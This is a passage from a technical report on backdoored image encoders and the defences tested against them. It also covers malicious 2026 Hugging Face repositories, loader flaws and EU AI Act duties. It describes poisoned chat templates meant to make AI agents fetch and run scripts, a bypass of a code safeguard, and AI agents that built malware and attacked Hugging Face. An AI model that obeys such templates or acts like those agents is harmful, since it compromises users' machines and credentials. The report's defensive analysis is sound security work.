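Filtering worked better than RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two defences used during pre-training. Targeted poisoning still succeeded against both in tests by Huang's group, although Zhang and colleagues had found that they made it less successful. Huang's group targeted only one image, so their result may be due to that image being an easy target.

Scoring CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, or about one processor-hour. Training the first encoder takes about another 100 processor-hours, and training the second one on the cleaned data takes about the same. A developer who was going to train an encoder anyway would therefore need about twice as much compute.

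The method also depends on poisoned images being rare. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ranking score fell to 63.00%, because a batch then contains about 200 poisoned images that can be one another's neighbours. Raising $k$ to 256 restored the score to 99.99%. The isolation of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation, though, because a batch at a 5% poisoning rate already contains about 100 of them and the score was still 99.87% with $k$ at 16. In the group's tests, an attacker who knew about the detector failed to evade it, but that attacker controlled the training process, which a data poisoner does not.

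The experiments don't cover image-only pre-training or triggers hidden in captions. A user who downloads a pre-trained encoder usually can't apply the detector, because it needs the pre-training data.

### Malicious repositories on Hugging Face

The attacks that investigators found in 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, mostly used ordinary malicious software. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* described a repository posing as a well-known language model. It contained no real weights, only a small file that gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. People or automated systems downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

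In May, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face under a similar name. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied the original description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software. The repository was among the hub's top trending, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the investigators thought the attacker had almost certainly inflated that count. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the investigators then found six more repositories with a similar script.

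The security company JFrog reported another case on 24 November, described in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent published a fake version of a small Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the malicious files and leaked its own keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

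Two days later, a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. A later check put the number of downloads at 2,807. Two of the five were language models with a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model ignores. The attacker later rewrote these models' chat templates, the short scripts that format a conversation before the model receives it, so that the models began each reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. The other three models had templates meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

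The attacks using these two models are the closest to the third-party attack in the encoder studies. A stranger republished what looked like a useful variant of a model, and it worked normally until the attacker changed the template. One of the two models had 1,488 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so users evidently do download altered models from accounts they know nothing about.

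The number of users who do so is harder to determine, because download counts include repeated and automated downloads and attackers can inflate them. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in a campaign JFrog traced mainly to 29 and 30 November, the attackers' accounts gave one another's projects about 340,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Popularity is therefore a poor reason to trust a repository. None of these reports describes a user who built a safety-critical classifier on an impersonated encoder.

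### Flaws in loading software

A user can also run an attacker's code without meaning to. In July, the security company Zafran disclosed flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading models that generate images, video and sound. The library has a setting that blocks unreviewed code that comes with a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library fetched a model in two steps but checked for such code only during the first. In one attack, someone could get their code past the check by changing the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the steps.

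Hugging Face had fixed the flaws on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published them, but anyone using an older version remained exposed. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, another Hugging Face library. Zafran's researchers warn that users often treat files from model repositories as passive data when some can run as code (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

An intruder who gained control of the hub could replace a well-known encoder at its official address without impersonating anyone. In July, an attack by AI agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence that the attackers had changed any public models or datasets, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

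### What a file scan can find

Investigators can find attached programs and poisoned templates by inspecting the files. Malspark's scanner checks for data after the end of the weights and for suspicious instructions in the template, and it can produce a clean copy of the file without changing the weights. Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads a template can see the logic an attacker has added. Scanners can miss these attacks when they check the wrong place, and the antivirus programs that Malspark tried did not flag the live files.

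A backdoor like BadEncoder's would pass such a scan, because it changes only the values of the weights. Malspark's result therefore does not show how many of the 3.27 million repositories have backdoored weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a large study of templates, explicitly excludes threats from weights and training data.

Counts of unsafe models also depend heavily on what the investigators include. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, compared with Malspark's five models. The article also mentions "hidden backdoors" that other companies found in 2024, but in security reporting that phrase usually means code that gives an attacker access to a computer, not a trained response to a trigger.

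### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor in a deployed encoder?

None of these investigations, the latest from early December 2026, reports a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a deployed encoder. The hub investigations were searches for malicious code and templates, so they would probably have missed such a backdoor.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely an existing backdoor would be to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering any reports, that at least one deployed encoder has a deliberate backdoor, and let $d$ be the probability that someone would have found and reported it. If there are no false reports, the probability after hearing of none is

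$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. If investigators would catch 90% of such backdoors, the absence of reports lowers the probability to 2.4%. If they would catch 5%, the probability falls only to 19.2%.

These values are invented, but there are good reasons to think $d$ is low. Ordinary validation doesn't reveal an encoder backdoor. Password-stealing software leaves files and network traffic, whereas a triggered encoder produces one wrong label, which looks like any other mistake. If an attacker seldom uses the trigger, investigators have few mistakes to study. Nobody tried to hide the birthday-cake backdoor, yet it was discovered only when researchers examined the feature vectors of a dataset that had been public since 2018.

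There may also be few such backdoors to find. Malicious code can steal passwords and cryptocurrency from any machine that runs it, and an attacker can use these immediately. An encoder backdoor is useful to an attacker only if someone builds a suitable classifier on that encoder and the attacker can then present the trigger to that classifier.

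## How a user can check an encoder

A hospital or carmaker that downloads an encoder has the weights, some clean images of its own and access to other public encoders. It rarely has the pre-training data, so it usually can't screen that data for poisoned images as Huang's group did. It also doesn't know whether the encoder has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose.

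To check for a backdoor, a user has to search for the trigger systematically or look for some other sign that an image has the wrong feature vector. Testing more clean images doesn't help, because a backdoored encoder handles them normally. Trying triggers at random is hopeless too. BadEncoder's main trigger was a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, and even if every pixel had to be black or white, there would be $2^{100}$ such patches, or about $10^{30}$.

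### Tests built for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, a test from 2019, searches for a trigger one class at a time. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that moves images from the other classes into that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the pattern for the target class should be unusually small. If $s_c$ is the size of the pattern for class $c$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median size over all classes, the anomaly index is

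$$\frac{|s_c - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde{s}|}$$

An index above 2 for an unusually small pattern raises the alarm. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation.

An encoder has no classes to search, so the user has to build a classifier first. The index also can't work for a two-class tumour detector, because any two different pattern sizes give both classes an index of 0.67, which is too low to raise the alarm. For example, if the sizes are 10 and 90, the median is 50, both sizes are 40 away from it, and the index for each class is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67.

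In the original BadEncoder tests in 2021, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored classifiers scores of 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL-10 photographs. None reached the level at which Neural Cleanse flags a backdoor, although the traffic-sign score came close.

In MNTD, the defender trains many clean and many backdoored example networks, then trains a separate classifier to tell them apart. Its accuracy on 20 classifiers, half of them built on BadEncoder encoders, was 0.50, the same as guessing. A version adapted to encoders reached 0.52 on three clean and three backdoored ones. That version required 200 clean encoders, a backdoored copy of each and a small share of the pre-training data, which few users could obtain. More example networks might have improved the result.

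PatchGuard is designed to limit the damage from a trigger without detecting it. It restricts how much any small region of an image can influence the classification. For some correctly classified images, it can prove that no patch below a given size would change the result. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, which was 0 for BadEncoder on all three tasks. PatchGuard did lower the attack success rate on traffic signs to 56.34%, so a certified accuracy of 0 doesn't mean the trigger always worked.

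### Checks built for encoders

Later checks work on the encoder or its feature vectors. MIMIC (Han and colleagues) tries to clean the encoder, while DEFUSE (Chen and colleagues) looks for suspicious images. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the encoder with others that the user trusts. Tuo Chen is the lead author of the last two papers.

| Check | Access to the encoder | What else the user needs | Result |
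|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Weights | Clean images | A verdict on the encoder |
| DeDe | Feature vectors | Clean images to train a decoder | A verdict on each image |
| DEFUSE | Feature vectors | Public images, an image generator and a trusted encoder | A verdict on each image |
| Platonic defence | Feature vectors | Clean images and trusted encoders | A verdict on each image, or a corrected feature vector |
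| MIMIC | Weights | Clean images and a trusted encoder or a substitute for one | A cleaned encoder |
| CLIP-Inspector | Weights of a CLIP model | Images unrelated to the task | A verdict on the model, and a repair |

A hospital could run DECREE once before using an encoder. The checks on individual images have to run on every slide during normal use, and someone has to decide what to do with the flagged slides.

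### Searching for a trigger without classes

DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes different images look alike to the encoder. With a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as in the birthday-cake search, and an image of height $H$ and width $W$, DECREE looks for

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \frac{\|m\|_1}{HW} \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x_i'),\, f'(x_j')\big) \approx 1$$

for altered images $x_i'$ and $x_j'$. The fraction is the share of the picture that the pattern covers. If a patch over a few per cent of the picture gives a dog, a house and a boat almost the same feature vector, the encoder probably has a backdoor. The user doesn't need to guess the target class.

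The search favours compact triggers, so it can miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. It also assumes the backdoor is already active in the encoder. Jin and colleagues ran DECREE on five encoders with Poison-then-Hide backdoors, before and after fine-tuning, and it flagged none of them. The pattern it recovered differed from the real trigger.

Chen and colleagues also tested DECREE when they developed DEFUSE, measuring how well it detected triggered images. It worked well against Carlini and Terzis's attack but caught only 0.1% of images with BadEncoder's trigger. This is surprising because their default trigger was a patch covering about 5% of the picture, the kind DECREE is meant to find. But DECREE was designed to test whole encoders, not individual images, so this may not be a fair test.

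### Redrawing an image from its feature vector

DeDe and DEFUSE both rebuild a picture from its feature vector. If a triggered photograph of a dog has the feature vector of a lorikeet, the rebuilt picture should look more like a lorikeet than a dog. DeDe trains a decoder on clean images and compares the original and rebuilt pictures pixel by pixel. This comparison becomes difficult at higher resolutions because a feature vector preserves the general content but loses most details. Even an accurate rebuilt picture may show the same dog in a different position.

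DEFUSE therefore compares what the pictures show. The user adapts a public image generator so that it draws pictures from the suspect encoder's feature vectors. If $g$ is the generator and $\phi$ is a trusted encoder, the score for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(g(f'(x)))\big)$$

A low score means the rebuilt picture shows something different from the original, so the user treats the original as suspicious. Chen's group used DINOv2 as the trusted encoder.

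The table shows how the three checks performed in these tests. "Caught" is the share of triggered images that the check flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged images that had a trigger. DRUPE and BadCLIP are two more attacks that tamper with the encoder's training. DRUPE is also designed to make the feature vectors of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of ordinary images.

| Attack | DECREE, caught | DECREE, correct | DeDe, caught | DeDe, correct | DEFUSE, caught | DEFUSE, correct |
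|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 0.1% | 41.2% | 71.0% | 51.6% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| CTRL | 56.9% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 50.6% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| BLTO | 70.4% | 66.7% | 51.4% | 52.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 76.7% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 55.4% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| BadEncoder | 0.1% | 42.8% | 69.2% | 61.0% | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| DRUPE | 0.1% | 40.0% | 38.1% | 74.1% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
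| BadCLIP | 68.1% | 74.5% | 79.7% | 51.6% | 92.2% | 83.2% |

Half of the test images appear to have had triggers, so random flagging would be correct about 50% of the time. DeDe's 96.2% for CTRL doesn't show that it can tell triggered images from clean ones, because it flagged nearly all the clean images as well. Chen's group attributes DeDe's poor results to image size. They used 224 × 224 pixels, while DeDe's developers had used 64 × 64.

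Even DEFUSE would raise too many false alarms in a hospital. With 100 triggered and 100 clean images, its figures for BadEncoder correspond to about 93 correct alarms and 17 false ones. If only one slide patch in 10,000 had a trigger, DEFUSE would probably catch it but would also flag around 1,700 clean patches. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers. When Chen's group put triggers in only 1% of the images and let each defence remove at most 10% of all the images, DEFUSE was effective only against Carlini and Terzis's attack.

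The user could also replace each picture with a version that the generator has partly redrawn. This lowered the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack from 95.2% to 8.0%, but only 22.0% of the triggered pictures then received the correct label. A tumour detector protected this way would still mislabel most triggered pictures, though usually not with the label the attacker chose.

### Comparing an encoder with trusted ones

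The Platonic defence takes its name from the hypothesis that large encoders become more alike in which images they treat as similar, even when trained separately. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement among models trained in quite different ways, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and almost none among networks with random weights. If several trusted encoders treat a picture as a dog and the suspect encoder treats it as a banana, a trigger may be the cause.

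The user can't compare the feature vectors directly, because their entries mean different things in different encoders. A small network first translates them into a common space. Let $h_s$ be the translated vector from the suspect encoder and $h_1, \dots, h_K$ those from $K$ trusted encoders. The energy score is

$$E = -\left(\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sim}(h_s, h_k) + \beta\right)$$

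where training sets the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Low energy means that the encoders agree. The network learns from matched sets, in which all the vectors come from one image, and mismatched sets, in which the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different image. This requires no labels and no triggered images.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is −5. If the average similarity is 0.7 for an ordinary photograph, the energy is −(7 − 5), or −2. If the trigger lowers the similarity to 0.3, the energy rises to −(3 − 5), or 2, so a threshold of 0 would separate the two.

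Chen's group used DINOv2 and SigLIP2, an image-text model, as the trusted encoders. The table compares average ranking scores, where guessing gives 50%. Decomp, Beatrix and DetectCLIP are other checks that judge individual images.

| Check | Image-only encoders, seven backdoors | Image-text encoders, two backdoors | Untampered encoder, five kinds of adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomp | 99% | 72% | 46% |
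| Beatrix | 97% | 59% | 39% |
| DeDe | 78% | 69% | 53% |
| DetectCLIP | 31% | 100% | 79% |
| Platonic defence | 94% | 95% | 76% |

The Platonic defence was the only check that scored above 90% for both kinds of encoder, though it didn't have the highest score in any column. That makes it useful to someone who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. For image-only encoders, its ranking scores ranged from 84% to 100%, depending on the backdoor.

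A second version of the method corrects suspicious feature vectors by moving them towards what the trusted encoders indicate. Across the seven backdoors in image-only encoders, it lowered the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. Noisy Alignment still succeeded about 18% of the time.

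### What the error bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the detector's errors. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the average energies of mismatched and matched sets, and let $\kappa$ describe how widely individual energies spread around each average. If the threshold lies halfway between the averages, an error requires an energy to stray by at least $\gamma/2$ in the wrong direction. For a distribution whose extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\kappa$, the chance of straying by $t$ is at most $\exp(-t^2/2\kappa^2)$. Putting in $t = \gamma/2$ gives

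$$\Pr(\text{error}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

This limit applies separately to false alarms on matched sets and misses on mismatched sets. The invented example has a gap of 4. With $\kappa = 1$, the limit is $\exp(-2)$, or about 0.14, so the detector might wrongly flag up to 14% of matched sets. If the gap doubles to 8, the limit falls to $\exp(-8)$, or about 0.0003.

The gap depends on how much the encoders have in common. Chen's group prove that, for an ideal energy score, the gap is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vectors and the trusted ones, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The trained score had a gap of about 3.2 in their experiments, but they don't give a value for $\kappa$. The limit would be about 27% if $\kappa = 1$, which would be of little use, and about 0.5% if $\kappa = 0.5$.

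The bound covers mismatched sets, in which the suspect encoder's vector comes from another image chosen at random. With a triggered image, the attacker chooses where the vector goes. Moving a dog to "banana" creates a large mismatch, but moving a tumour patch to "no tumour" may create a much smaller one, because both kinds of patch show stained tissue and trusted encoders trained mainly on everyday photographs may hardly distinguish them. The same could happen with two similar traffic signs. The tests used ImageNet pictures, so they don't show how well the method would work on such classes.

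The trusted encoders must also be clean. In a separate test, Chen's group used four of them and varied which were corrupted. With all four clean, the corrected vectors were 62.5% accurate and the attack never succeeded. Corrupting only SigLIP2 raised the attack's success rate to 25.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 32.7%. Corrupting any one of the other three left the success rate at 0%. With two corrupted encoders, the success rate ranged from 0% to 0.5% if SigLIP2 was clean and from 46.2% to 78.2% if it was not. A user therefore can't assume that a majority of clean encoders will protect against a corrupted one.

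A user who has trusted encoders might build the classifier on one of those instead. Comparing the suspect encoder with them makes more sense when the suspect encoder is much better at the task, as one trained on tissue slides might be at classifying such slides. But the trusted encoders may handle those slides too poorly for the comparison to be reliable.

### Cleaning the encoder

The user could also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to reproduce a clean encoder's feature vectors and the parts of each image that influence its internal layers. It gives more weight to layers that share more information with the final feature vector. If no clean encoder is available, the user can use a pruned copy of the suspect one instead. Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them.

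Jin and colleagues tested MIMIC and six other defences on Poison-then-Hide, the attack that survived full fine-tuning on tumour slides. The tests used satellite pictures in 45 classes. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned models, but the true target class was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious. DECREE flagged none. DeDe appeared to reduce the attack's success only because it rejected 79% of clean pictures with ResNet-50. The trigger still worked on 95.56% of the pictures DeDe let through.

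The other four defences alter the model. The table shows the attack success rate before each defence, after it, and after the user then trained the repaired model on clean pictures.

| Defence | Success before | Success after the defence | Success after more clean training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 87.05% | 20.13% | 47.63% | 92.38% |
| MIMIC, clean encoder as guide | 87.05% | 0.33% | 6.70% | Not reported |
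| MIMIC, pruned encoder as guide | 87.05% | 2.89% | 25.06% | Not reported |
| MARTINI | 99.51% | 99.85% | 81.50% | 91.83% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 60.41% | 2.15% | Not reported | 95.07% |

Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further training restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor. MARTINI, which reconstructs triggered pictures and retrains the model on their correct labels, reduced accuracy to 61.97% without weakening the attack. The MARTINI comparison is less certain because its starting figures match those of the encoder before the attacker hid the backdoor, whereas the paper describes a fine-tuned model.

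MIMIC's 0.33% is suspiciously low. If the 45 classes are equally common, about 2.2% of the test pictures show parking lots, the target class, and a working classifier should label most of those correctly even with the trigger present. A rate of 0.33% suggests that the classifier could no longer recognise parking lots. After more clean training, the rate was 6.70%, which may be a good result, but the user needed a clean encoder to get it.

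CLIP-Inspector was the only clear success. It searches for a trigger using images unrelated to the user's task, then uses the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. After repair, the attack's success rate was 2.15%, about what genuine images of parking lots would produce. The method works only on CLIP models, and Jin's group had to adapt it because its developers designed it for learned prompts. The paper doesn't report how many clean models CLIP-Inspector would flag.

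Yang and colleagues tested six defences on BadBone, the attack that responds only when an image has both the trigger and the user's learned border. Neural Cleanse scored all six backdoored models between 1.03 and 1.45, below its alarm level, and ABS, which also reconstructs triggers, classified all six as clean. Nearly all of MNTD's 50 detectors flagged the two models based on BiT, a network pre-trained on more images than the others, but only 2% to 40% flagged the other four. Yang and colleagues don't report a result for an untampered BiT network, so MNTD may have flagged those two models because BiT is unusual.

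Three other defences tried to remove BadBone's backdoor. NAD, a form of distillation, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 91.04% to 81.72%, but the attack still succeeded 99.10% of the time. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from ResNet-18 and reduced its accuracy from 77.52% to 13.94%. CLP removed it, but accuracy fell to 52.10%. None of the six defences both removed the backdoor and kept the classifier useful.

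### Have the checks faced an attacker who knows them?

An attacker who has read about a check can adjust the attack to avoid it. Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE against an attacker who knew the full method and altered the triggered pictures to raise their scores. On 50 pictures, the ranking score fell to 78%. Adding random noise to the altered pictures raised the ranking score to 90%, but the researchers didn't report testing an attack that accounted for the noise. They also found little effect from adding triggered pictures to the data used to adapt the generator, even at 30,000 pictures, about 3.3% of the total.

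The corresponding test of the Platonic defence covers an attacker who corrupts the trusted encoders, but not one who keeps them clean and trains the suspect encoder to look normal beside them. DRUPE is closer to this second kind of attack because it is designed to avoid detection, but it was not designed against either of these newer checks. Neither DEFUSE nor the Platonic defence was tested on Poison-then-Hide or BadBone, and CLIP-Inspector succeeded against an attack that was not designed to evade it.

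### Provenance and repeated tests

Provenance is the record of where an encoder came from and who has changed it. A provider can sign the weights with a secret cryptographic key, and users can check the signature with a matching public key. If anyone alters a single weight, the check fails. This stops a third party from passing off a backdoored copy as the original, provided the user knows which public key belongs to the real provider. Otherwise, an impostor could sign the copy with their own key, and it would pass the check if the user trusted the impostor's public key.

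A signature doesn't show that the original encoder is free of backdoors. The provider may have planted one, or the encoder may have learned one from poisoned web images without the provider knowing. A fuller record would also identify the training data and any earlier model the provider started from. This would help users find out whether they are affected if someone later discovers poison in a dataset.

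Users should also test the model again after adapting it. In the satellite experiment, Jin and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.01% for Poison-then-Hide on the released encoder and 87.05% after fine-tuning. Even a perfect test for an active trigger would have found almost nothing before fine-tuning. The rebounds after pruning and MIMIC show that a repair can also fail later, so the final test should follow the last round of training. Users who keep the original download can also run newer checks on it.

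A hospital could also train a second tumour detector on an unrelated encoder and send patches to a pathologist when the two detectors disagree. Unlike general-purpose trusted encoders, the second detector would have learned the difference between tumour and healthy tissue. In Jin's hospital test, the DINOv2 detector was 99.32% accurate and the CLIP detector 94.23%, so two detectors with those accuracies would disagree on at most about 6.5% of clean patches. The two encoders would need to come from different sources, because one attacker might have tampered with both if they shared a source. None of these papers tested this arrangement.

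### Legal duties

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025) provides a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Poisoned pre-training images fall under backdoor poisoning, and direct changes to an encoder's weights fall under model poisoning. The taxonomy is guidance and creates no legal duties.

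Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A downloaded encoder is such a component. The article doesn't specify a test or set a maximum attack success rate.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

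Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers AI in medical devices that require an outside assessment, which would include many tumour detectors. It doesn't apply directly to cars, although the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, which would exclude many face checks at doors.

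The company that sells the high-risk system has to meet Article 15, even if someone else trained the encoder. The Act requires a component's supplier to agree in writing to give the company the information and technical help it needs. But suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds on a specialised open-source encoder may therefore be responsible for its security without any right to be told how the developer trained it.
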